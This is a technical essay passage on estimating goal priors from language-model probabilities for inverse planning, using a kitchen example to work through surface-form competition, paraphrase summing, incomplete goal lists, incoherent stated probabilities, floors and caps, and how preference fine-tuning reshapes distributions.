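The division removes the effect of wording, since the ratio for tea is 0.8 whichever wording the program scores. But it also removes the base rate, which is how common each goal is, so tea gets 0.27 instead of 0.40. If the context is irrelevant, such as the color of the kitchen walls, every ratio is 1 and the prior is uniform. Filling a hot-water bottle, with a true probability of 0.01, would then get 0.25 on a list of four goals.

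By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the probability of the context given the goal, so it is a likelihood and still needs a prior. Multiplying the ratios by the base rates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 gives exactly the right probabilities for seven in the morning. Those base rates would have to come from somewhere else, such as a survey of how people spend their time, because multiplying by the model's general probability for the same wording would only undo the division.

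This problem doesn't show up in most exam questions because common phrases aren't correct more often than other answers. ARC Easy may be an exception. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among its answers and suspect that it favors phrases that are likely in any context. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) also object that the score penalizes answers that fit many questions. Making tea is such an answer because people do it at most times of day.

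### A limit on the damage

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to measure the competition directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. For each listed wording ℓ, let *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the set of all wordings with the same meaning. The amount of surface-form competition is the total probability that the listed wordings miss:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(P(G_\ell \mid c) - P(\ell \mid c)\bigr)$$

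In the first kitchen table, this is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.40. Nobody can normally write down every wording of a goal, but the probabilities of all the goals together cannot exceed one. If *M* is the total probability of the listed wordings, then

$$0 \le \text{SFC} \le 1 - M$$

This assumes that no listed wording is the beginning of another. In the kitchen example, *M* is 0.60, so the limit is 0.40. The actual amount is also 0.40 because the three goals cover every possibility. In practice, some of the missing probability belongs to unlisted goals.

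The limit gives a simple test of whether competition could have changed the top answer. It could not have done so if

$$1 - M < P(\text{top}) - P(\text{second})$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what a person should use to get into water. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the missing 0.10 would raise "puddle" to only 0.45, even if all of it belonged to other words for a puddle. The kitchen example fails this test because the missing 0.40 is far more than the 0.08 gap between coffee and tea.

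Showing the model the options makes it more likely to use the listed wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried three prompts, each with up to eight worked examples. The first contained only the question. The second also listed the options as text, and the model scored the full text of each. The third gave each option a letter, and the model scored only the letters. The table shows the percentage of questions that failed the test with two worked examples, as a range over MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It covers the three models with instruction training, which are Google's FLAN-T5 XXL and two versions of GPT-3, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003.

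| Prompt | davinci-instruct-beta | FLAN-T5 XXL | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 95–99% | 94–99% | 80–98% |
| Options listed as text | 24–31% | 1–10% | 4–8% |
| Options with letters | 2–4% | 0–1% | 0–0.2% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues' main finding, that competition could have affected at most 5% of answers, therefore applies only to the lettered format. The figures are upper limits, because the top answer may still be right when a question fails the test. But they cover only probability that goes to text other than the letters, so a model could still choose a different letter if option A read "brew a cup of tea" instead of "make tea".

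Listing the options also made some base models much less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, with two examples in the prompt, GPT-3 curie's accuracy fell from 58.3% when it saw only the question to 21.0% when it also saw lettered options, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The larger GPT-3 davinci fell from 68.9% to 50.8%, while text-davinci-003 rose from 75.6% to 82.8%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend lettered options for instruction-trained models, without Holtzman and colleagues' division, which lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy to 77.8%. For base models, they recommend the division and no list of options. The division would be a poor choice for a goal prior because it removes the base rates. These models are old, and newer base models may handle lettered options better.

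### A safe top answer with unsafe numbers

Inverse planning requires accurate odds between goals, not just the correct top goal. Suppose tea has probability 0.55, coffee has 0.35, and 0.10 is missing. Tea is the top goal wherever the missing 0.10 belongs, and rescaling gives odds of 0.55/0.35 = 1.57 in its favor. But the true odds could be anywhere from 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, if the missing probability all belongs to other wordings of coffee, to 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, if it all belongs to other wordings of tea, and the test cannot narrow this range.

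The probabilities of rare goals are much less certain. Suppose the listed wordings have probabilities of 0.60 for tea, 0.29 for coffee and 0.01 for filling a hot-water bottle, with 0.10 missing again. Tea passes the test easily, but the hot-water bottle's true probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11. If filling the kettle has a likelihood of 0.6 under this goal, the goal's posterior after the person fills it could be 0.01 or 0.12.

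Goals are also more likely than exam answers to fail the test, because their probability is usually less concentrated. In the true kitchen prior, the probabilities of tea and coffee differ by only 0.20. If the two were equally common, any missing probability could change which came first.

### Adding up several wordings

The most direct fix is to score several wordings of each goal. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, did this for exam questions. Their method, ParaEval, has another language model write five paraphrases of each answer option, then scores the option by its most probable wording.

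In their tests, one model gave "Talc is softer than diamonds" a log-probability of −18.5 and "Diamond is harder than talc" −10.5, which makes the second about 3,000 times as probable. They also trained two English models with a billion parameters each, one on a set of documents and the other on the same documents translated into Spanish and back, so the two should have learned the same facts in different words. With ordinary scoring, the first model was 2.3 percentage points more accurate on ARC Easy and 4.4 points on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, it was 0.1 points ahead on ARC Easy and 1.3 points behind on HellaSwag.

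A comparison of English and Spanish models also tested the earlier repairs. On ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points with plain scoring, by 8.0 after dividing by the number of tokens, and by 4.4 with mutual information. The gap nearly disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. Janeiro and colleagues report that wording still affects larger open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

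ParaEval's method of taking the most probable wording suits testing whether a model has learned a fact in any form, but not estimating a prior over goals. In the kitchen example, the program already used the most probable wording of each goal, so ParaEval would give the same 0.33, 0.47 and 0.20. The program should instead add the probabilities of each goal's different wordings, which gives tea its full 0.50.

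Janeiro and colleagues also tested adding. For English models of three sizes, adding was about 0.6 points more accurate than taking the maximum on ARC questions and almost identical on HellaSwag. Averaging the log-probabilities was less accurate in every case. Adding therefore does not reduce accuracy, at least on exams.

Summing over paraphrases still understates tea relative to coffee if the paraphrases cover 95% of coffee's probability but only 70% of tea's. The program also has to drop any paraphrase that begins with another paraphrase. For example, the probability of "make tea" already includes that of "make tea in the blue pot". ParaEval prompts for short, medium and long versions of each option, which makes such overlaps more likely.

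Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities of different wordings in the same way and keeps a separate entry for text that matches none of them. In an example about a patient, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases still total 0.60.

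Dixon warns that this total is still a probability of text. In the example, a correction fitted to cases with known answers changes the 0.60 to 0.51. In tests with two language models, on financial text and simulated cases, probabilities derived from the wordings did better than the numbers the models wrote out. They were largely stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence affected them. An engineer who uses this method for goals should therefore give the details of every scene in the same order.

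### Rewording and stated numbers

When a model states a goal's probability, different wordings of the goal don't compete with each other, but the number can still depend on the wording. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with 11 models on factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They then measured how much a model's confidence varied within the largest group, and how much more it varied between answers with different meanings.

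| Measure | Stated confidence, SciQ | Sequence likelihood, SciQ | Stated confidence, PopQA | Sequence likelihood, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, same meaning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Extra difference, different meanings | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Stated confidence was steadier when the wording changed, but it also hardly moved when the meaning changed. A model that wrote "70%" after every answer would be perfectly steady, but its numbers would be useless. These models judged one answer at a time. A request for a goal prior shows all the goals together, which should make them easier to tell apart, but steady numbers still wouldn't be evidence of good ones.

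The wording of the request for a probability also affects the answer. Rewording the instructions for answering the question changed stated confidence very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for the number itself, the standard deviation rose from 0.014 to 0.087. If a goal prior varied that much, a typical request might return between 0.41 and 0.59 for tea. Averaging the numbers from several versions of the request would reduce this variation.

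### Rewording and sampled answers

Sampling counts every wording that the model produces, so apart from mistakes in grouping, the remaining problem is the wording of the question.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared asking one question six times with asking six paraphrases of it once each. For example, they reworded "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They measured how widely the answers spread. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a randomly chosen wrong answer came with a wider spread than a randomly chosen right one 79.0% of the time with one wording and 84.9% of the time with six. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figure rose from 66.8% to 69.6%.

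Like the test of semantic entropy, Cox and colleagues' test measures only how well the spread separates right answers from wrong ones, although they call the result an improvement in calibration. The result does show that asking the question in a new wording gave more information than getting another answer to the old wording.

The benefit depended on the model. With 12 answers per question on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the figure from 79.2% to 83.6% for Llama 2 Chat, which had preference fine-tuning, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for its base version.

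For a goal prior, the program can spread its samples over several wordings at little extra cost. Suppose tea's average share is 0.50, but it varies between wordings of the question with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical error for 50 answers is then:

| Wordings of the question | Answers per wording | Typical error in tea's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.07 |

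More answers to one wording would never bring the error below 0.10, while five wordings remove most of the avoidable error.

The wordings must mean the same thing. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI systems recommend brands, points out that adding "for a small nonprofit" to a question can legitimately change the answer. Similarly, "someone gets up and goes into the kitchen" suggests early morning, while "someone walks into the kitchen" does not. Averaging over both would mix the priors for two different situations.

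Some apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from the program that reads the answers. *Measuring GEO Visibility* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025) in which accepting any answer with the right meaning reduced the variation between prompts. When a language model groups the answers by meaning, the wording of its own instructions can affect the result. If a reworded question changes the model's answer from "make tea" to "tea", and the grouping model puts them in different groups, the prior changes even though the answers mean the same thing.

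The models Cox and colleagues used are old, and newer ones are less sensitive to the prompt in at least one respect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test: no added instructions, an expert persona and a restricted answer format. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two percentage points across all three. But the study did not paraphrase the questions, and it measured only accuracy. A model could give tea a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another and still choose tea both times.

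## What the probabilities should sum over

Rescaling the scores to sum to one is correct only if the person has exactly one of the listed goals. The list must be complete, and none of its goals may include another. A closed list, such as the three trophies on a game-show course, meets both conditions by design. A list of goals in a kitchen is open, because nobody can write down everything people do there.

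### A goal missing from the list

Suppose 40% of people who enter the kitchen want to make tea, 24% want coffee, 16% want to wash up and 20% want to feed the cat, but the engineer leaves out feeding the cat. Even if the model's probabilities for the other three goals are right, dividing them by their total of 0.80 turns them into 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This spreads the missing 0.20 across those goals in proportion to their original probabilities.

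The odds of tea over coffee are still correct, so the omission does no harm if the program only compares listed goals. The omission matters if an assistant fetches the teabags whenever the probability of tea reaches 0.45, because that probability is now above the threshold when it should be below it. It matters much more when the person does want to feed the cat and, for example, opens the cupboard where the tins are.

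| Goal | True prior | Rescaled prior | Likelihood of opening the cupboard | True posterior | Program's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Make coffee | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Wash up | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Feed the cat | 0.20 | not listed | 0.50 | 0.91 | not listed |

Nothing in the last column looks wrong. The only warning is the low sum of prior times likelihood before the division, which is the probability the program had given to this action. The sum is 0.012 here, compared with 0.49 when the person filled the kettle in the first example. A low sum can mean that a goal is missing or that the person did something unusual, such as dropping a spoon.

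*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete list of goals with an open one. A robot helped a simulated person cook one of 30 recipes, over 967 simulated meals. In one version the robot had all 30 recipes, and in the other a language model proposed and dropped goals as the person acted. When the robot could not ask questions, it took an average of 1.9 unnecessary steps per meal with the complete list and 4.9 without it. The robot's first guess was right 62.5% of the time with the list and 57.5% without it, but the right recipe was among its top three guesses 88.9% of the time with the list and 98.1% without it.

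### A goal that contains another

Without the cat, tea, coffee and washing up again have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the engineer adds "make a hot drink", which has a probability of 0.8, the total is 1.8. Dividing each probability by 1.8 gives 0.28 for tea, 0.17 for coffee, 0.11 for washing up and 0.44 for a hot drink. Washing up loses nearly half its probability because the list counts every tea and coffee drinker twice.

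A total of 1.8 at least shows that something is wrong. Lettered options give no such sign, because the model has to divide its probability among the letters. If it puts 0.4 on "make a hot drink", the program cannot determine how much of that belongs to tea.

Merging the overlapping goals into one option, "make tea or coffee", may not fix the problem. The merged option should get a probability of 0.8, but a model may give it less than it gave one of the goals alone. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) tested merged options on decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. On one multiple-choice question about an image, the smallest model gave 0.98 to the correct answer, that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged "upper left" with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option 0.31.

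When options were merged, the smallest of five models gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the total it gave the separate options, across 3,427 merged options. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than the most probable of its separate options alone. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, still fell short of the total by 5.4 points on average. Training on correct answers did not reduce this inconsistency, but training on regrouped versions of the questions more than halved it.

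For the smallest model, the geometric mean of the parts' probabilities predicted a merged option's probability much better than their sum did. In the kitchen example, tea is 2.5 times as probable as washing up, and coffee is 1.5 times as probable. A merged "tea or coffee" option should therefore be 4 times as probable as washing up, which gives it a probability of 0.80. Using the geometric mean, 1.94, lowers that to 0.66 and raises washing up from 0.20 to 0.34. An engineer can avoid this error by listing tea and coffee separately and having the program add their probabilities.

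Noh and colleagues also removed options, which should leave the ratios among the remaining options unchanged, as dividing by their total does. Instead, the smallest model's answers moved by an average total variation distance of 0.064. So if the list is in the prompt, leaving the cat off it can also change the odds of tea over coffee.

### Asking about goals one at a time

An engineer can ask about each goal separately, so that the other goals cannot affect the answer. The probabilities then need not sum to one. Li, He and Li (2026) measured this in *Beyond Calibration*, using 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. They asked a yes/no question about each label and added up the three probabilities of "yes". For Jev, a commercial decision model, the total averaged 1.14 and was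 above one for 159 of the 160 items. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose "yes" and "no" token probabilities they read directly, the total averaged 0.71.

Dividing the separate yes/no probabilities by their total does not reproduce the probabilities the models give when one question includes all three labels. Jev's two sets of probabilities differed by an average of 0.091 per label before rescaling and 0.096 after. For Qwen3.8-27B, rescaling reduced the average difference from 0.131 to 0.085. Li and colleagues advise against treating separate yes/no probabilities as a distribution.

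People's separate judgments also tend to add up to more than one when there are three or more possibilities. Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) explains this by saying that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s(A)*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

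$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Describing an event in parts can increase its support. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) says this "unpacking" draws attention to the components. Suppose "make a hot drink" has a support of 6 and "wash up" has 4, so the hot drink has a probability of 6/10, or 0.60. If tea and coffee have supports of 5 and 3 when named, "make tea or coffee" has a probability of 8/12, or 0.67.

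The evidence for this effect in language models is mixed. Jev's total of 1.14 fits the theory, but Qwen3.8-27B's 0.71 does not. Li and colleagues also compared "the label is not X" with "the label is either Y or Z", which describes the same event in parts. The theory predicts a higher probability for the second description, but Jev's was 0.050 lower and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.063 lower.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest a different explanation. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and about combinations of each pair. They then calculated sums that should come to zero, such as

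$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

As with people, the sums were further from zero when they had more added terms than subtracted ones. The larger models did better, but none was fully consistent.

Zhu and Griffiths propose that the models, like people, behave as if they combined a limited number of samples with a prior belief centered on 0.5. If the underlying probability is θ, the average stated probability is then

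$$(1 - 2c)\,\theta + c$$

where *c* is larger when there are fewer samples or the prior belief is stronger. The sum above should then come to *c* instead of zero. They acknowledge that the results do not clearly separate this account from a rival one based on random noise.

Under this formula, the separate probabilities of *k* exclusive goals that cover every possibility add up to 1 + (*k* − 2)*c*, so the total is 1 for two goals and 1 + *c* for three. Jev's total of 1.14 would make *c* equal to 0.14. Jev should then underrate "either Y or Z" by 0.047, which is close to the measured shortfall of 0.043. But the formula is at best a partial explanation, because Jev's probabilities for "not X" were nearly right on average, and a pull towards 0.5 cannot produce Qwen3.8-27B's total of 0.71.

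A small pull towards 0.5 distorts a long list of goals much more than a short one. If *c* is 0.05 and three goals have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, asking about each goal separately and then rescaling gives 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. A longer list might have tea at 0.40, coffee at 0.24, washing up at 0.16, and 20 rare goals at 0.01 each. With the same *c*, the model states about 0.06 for each rare goal, and its stated probabilities add up to 2.05. After rescaling, tea has fallen to 0.20 and the combined probability of the rare goals has risen from 0.20 to 0.58.

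### A betting test for inconsistent probabilities

Filbry and colleagues treated a model's stated probabilities as betting prices to test whether they could belong to one distribution. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6, then 0.60 is the fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to the only alternative. Someone who buys both tickets at these prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1, losing 0.10 whichever event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever the stated probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

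They looked for three kinds of violation, using ten sets of forecasting questions for each:

| Rule | Requirement | Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate chats |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | "At least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict: 3%; a toll of "four figures": 10% |
| Monotonicity | An event is at least as probable as any event it contains | Russia controls at least 70% of the Donbas: 60%; at least 75%: 80% |
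| Normalization | An event and its opposite sum to one | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan: 35%; it does not: 88% |

All three errors could occur in a goal prior. The first would change a goal's probability when only its wording changes, the second would make wanting tea more probable than wanting a hot drink, and the third would make the probabilities add up to the wrong total.

When each question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one chat, so that the model could see its earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 sets for Gemma-4-31B, both of which reasoned before answering. Qwen-2.5-32B, which has no reasoning mode, improved markedly but remained less consistent than the other two. It is also an older model, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference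 is due to reasoning.

The rates in separate chats are high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Two independent answers that vary at random will seldom sum to exactly 100%. Rescaling 50% and 55% would barely change a prior, but the 35% and 88% for Taiwan conflict seriously. A shared chat guarantees consistency but not accuracy. If a model first gives tea 0.9, it can stay consistent by giving everything else a total of 0.1, even if the 0.9 was wrong.

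Jhang found a smaller effect in newer models, using descriptions of people. For instance, a keen birdwatcher is less likely to be a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. Jhang subtracted the broader statement's probability from the narrower one's. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, this difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the models were asked about the statements separately than when they were asked about them together. Even when asked separately, Claude and one Gemini setting correctly gave the narrower statement a lower probability on average.

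A model that correctly answers a familiar problem of this kind may still get a new version wrong. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev on whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original description of the person and wrongly in all 500 with an edited one.

Sending the questions together helps only if the model considers its other answers when it answers each one. When Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item into one request, Jev's answers changed no more than when they repeated the same request. With a language model, the probabilities also depend on the instruction. Jhang cites one study in which confidences for several listed candidates often summed to more than one. In another study Jhang cites, asking for a distribution that sums to one improved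 calibration on several datasets but worsened it on a set of hard mathematics problems.

*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu and Yan, 2025) trains a second network to extract probabilities that obey the addition rule from a model's internal representations, rather than using the model's stated numbers. The extracted probabilities were more consistent than the stated ones, but the tests covered only an event and its opposite, and the method needs a model with public weights.

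### Room for something else

A catch-all goal, "something not on this list", makes any list complete. It can have its own letter, as in KnowNo, or its own stated probability. Inverse planning also needs its likelihood, the probability of an action given that the person wants something nobody listed. By the rules of probability, this is an average over the unlisted goals:

$$P(a \mid \text{other}) = \sum_{g \notin L} P(g \mid \text{other})\,P(a \mid g)$$

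Here *L* is the list. Calculating the average would require the very goals that are missing from it.

The engineer's guess at the catch-all's likelihood can decide the result. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.10, and tea, coffee and washing up have priors of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The person opens the cupboard where the tins are, and the likelihoods for the three named goals are the same as before. The catch-all's posterior is 0.04 if the engineer sets its likelihood at 0.005, 0.32 at 0.05, and 0.82 at 0.5.

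*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compute this likelihood. Its program, GOOD, infers a user's goals from a conversation, for example about groceries. For each goal on its list, GOOD prompts a model to role-play a person who has that goal, then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the user's words. The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", which GOOD scores using the same prompt with the goal left out.

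If the Unspecified Goal explains the user's words best, GOOD asks a language model to propose new goals, then rescores the whole list. Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". A person with no stated goal is more likely to say this than one who wants cocoa or noodles, so GOOD looks for other goals. If the Unspecified Goal still ranks first, GOOD takes no action that round. GOOD also removes goals that a language model judges irrelevant or that stay in last place for several rounds.

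The Unspecified Goal describes a person with no stated goal, who might want anything, including cocoa. Its likelihood is therefore roughly an average over all goals, listed and unlisted. Because it overlaps with the other goals on the list, like "make a hot drink", its posterior is not a sound estimate of the probability that the list is missing the person's goal.

The overlap also makes the Unspecified Goal useful for detecting missing goals. An average can't exceed its largest component, so the Unspecified Goal can come first only if an unlisted goal explains the words better than every listed one. In the kitchen, the average likelihood of filling the kettle is 0.49, below tea's 0.6. With the cat included, the average likelihood of opening the tin cupboard is 0.11, above the 0.02 of the best listed goal. But if someone fills the kettle for a hot-water bottle, tea explains the action well,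 so the missing goal goes undetected. The method also works only if a model role-playing without a goal reflects the true mix of goals.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring on multiple-choice questions whose 20 candidate goals were four rewordings of each of five answers. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 88.3% to 86.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one, so it does little harm when the right goal is listed. The right answer was always listed, so the test did not measure how reliably the Unspecified Goal flags a missing one.

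A newly proposed goal also needs a prior and a score for everything the person has already done. The program can take the prior from the catch-all, for example by moving 0.06 of its 0.10 to feeding the cat. Filbry and colleagues add animals to a list of candidates during a game of Twenty Questions. They score each new animal against every earlier question and answer, then rescale the probabilities over the current list. They note that strict Bayesian updating would not allow such additions.

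### Floors and caps

A floor is a minimum probability for every listed goal. It protects against the zeros that rounding, small samples and mistaken reasoning produce. Filbry and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to identify a fictional protein from test results without simulating the calculation. It gave two of the four candidates a probability of exactly zero, when their correct probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26.

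Suppose feeding the cat is on the list this time, but the model rounds its probability down to zero and gives 0.5 to tea, 0.3 to coffee and 0.2 to washing up. The person opens the tin cupboard and then picks up the cat's bowl. Picking up the bowl has a likelihood of 0.6 for feeding the cat, 0.02 for washing up and 0.002 for each of tea and coffee. The table shows the probability of feeding the cat under four different floors.

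| Floor | Before any action | After the cupboard | After the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The program ends up giving washing up a probability of 0.83 with no floor, but a floor of 0.01 lets two actions correct the mistake. Filbry and colleagues use a value of one in a million to avoid dividing by zero when they compare distributions. That value suits their purpose, but in the kitchen example it would delay the correction until the person did something else that pointed to the cat.

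A high floor takes too much from the common goals when the list is long. With 100 rare goals, a floor of 0.01 gives them a combined weight of 1, which halves the probability of tea after rescaling. It is safer to fix the total. The program can mix the prior with equal probabilities for all *k* listed goals:

$$P'(g) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,P(g) + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

With ε = 0.04 and four goals, each goal gets a probability of at least 0.01. With 100 goals, each gets at least 0.0004, and the common goals still lose only 4% of their probability.

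Applying the floor only at the start keeps a bad prior from ruling out a goal, but several actions that point to tea can still push the cat's probability close to zero. If the person then finishes the tea and turns to the cat, its probability will be slow to rise. Applying the floor again after every action prevents this, and amounts to assuming a small chance that the person has switched goals.

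A cap sets a maximum probability, such as the 0.95 used for Fu and colleagues' robot arm, so that no goal becomes certain. It doesn't replace a floor, because if the program shares the leftover 0.05 among the other goals in proportion to their current probabilities, a goal at zero stays at zero. Neither a floor nor a cap gives any probability to a goal that is not on the list.

### What each method needs

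Token scores need rescaling to sum to one, because the listed descriptions account for only part of the model's probability. The remainder cannot serve as the prior for the catch-all option, because some of it belongs to other wordings of the listed goals. If the options are lettered, the catch-all should have its own letter and appear in each position in turn, like the other options.

When the model states its probabilities as numbers, the program should ask for the probabilities of all the goals, including the catch-all, in one reply and ask that they sum to one. It should check the total before rescaling. A total of 1.02 is probably rounding, but a total of 1.8 suggests that the model rated each goal separately or that some goals overlap.

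Each goal's share of the sampled answers is a probability, and these sum to one only over the goals that have come up. The program should reserve some probability for a catch-all that covers every other goal, for example by using the Good–Turing estimate. If 3 of 50 answers each name a goal that no other answer names, the catch-all gets 3/50, or 0.06, and the program multiplies every other share by 0.94.

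## What preference fine-tuning does to the numbers, and what repairs them

A goal prior can sum to one over a complete list of goals and still be wrong because of the model's training. Nearly every chat model has had preference fine-tuning, which rewards the answers people like best. Those preferences have little to do with how many people go into a kitchen to make tea, so this training can move the model's probabilities away from the true shares of people with each goal.

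### How a reward changes a distribution

The best-known form of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model towards answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, write the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, as

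$$L(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}[r(g)] + \beta\, D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here *p*₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, *p* is the new one, *r(g)* is the reward for answer *g*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The distribution with the smallest loss is

$$p^*(g) = \frac{p_0(g)\,\exp\bigl(r(g)/\beta\bigr)}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute *p*\* into the divergence between *p* and *p*\*:

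$$\beta\,D(p \,\|\, p^*) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}[r(g)] + \beta\,D(p \,\|\, p_0) + \beta \ln Z$$

The right-hand side is the loss plus a constant, so the loss is smallest when the left-hand side is, which happens when *p* equals *p*\*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the likelihood. This is a problem for anyone who wants a prior over human goals, because a rater's approval takes the place of evidence about what people do.

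Without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the single answer with the highest reward. Mukobi and colleagues saw this with their own training method, a simpler alternative to RLHF. When they left out the penalty, the model got the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. With a penalty weight of 0.35, its answers stayed almost as varied as the starting model's, but its rewards were slightly lower.

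What happens to a goal prior depends on what earns the reward. Suppose raters favor typical text, perhaps because familiar phrases are easier to read, and the reward rises by α for each unit of log-probability under the starting model. The formula then raises every starting probability to a power:

$$p(g) \propto p_0(g)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the power is 2.5. The table compares this with two other kinds of reward.

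| | Starting model | Typical text rewarded | Washing up rewarded | Correct answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Make coffee | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Wash up | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Tea, after the person fills the kettle | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

A reward for typical text exaggerates existing differences in probability, and the rarest goals shrink by the largest factor. If filling a hot-water bottle starts at 0.01, raising the probabilities to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduces it to about 0.00004. A program would then need about 72,000 samples, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of seeing that goal at least once.

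In the washing-up column, washing up earns one more unit of reward than each of the other goals, because raters like answers that make people sound considerate. At β = 0.5, that multiplies its odds relative to each of them by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4.

The last column shows training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they do not penalize being confidently wrong. If the correct answer is the goal the person turns out to have, the average reward for naming a goal is the share of people who have it. The column uses average rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 0.1.

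Real training seldom reaches the optimum exactly. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a further distortion called preference collapse. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the trained model often gives that answer much more than 60% of the probability it assigns to the pair. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

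### What a temperature can undo

A temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses a power of 2.5. It turns 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, apart from rounding.

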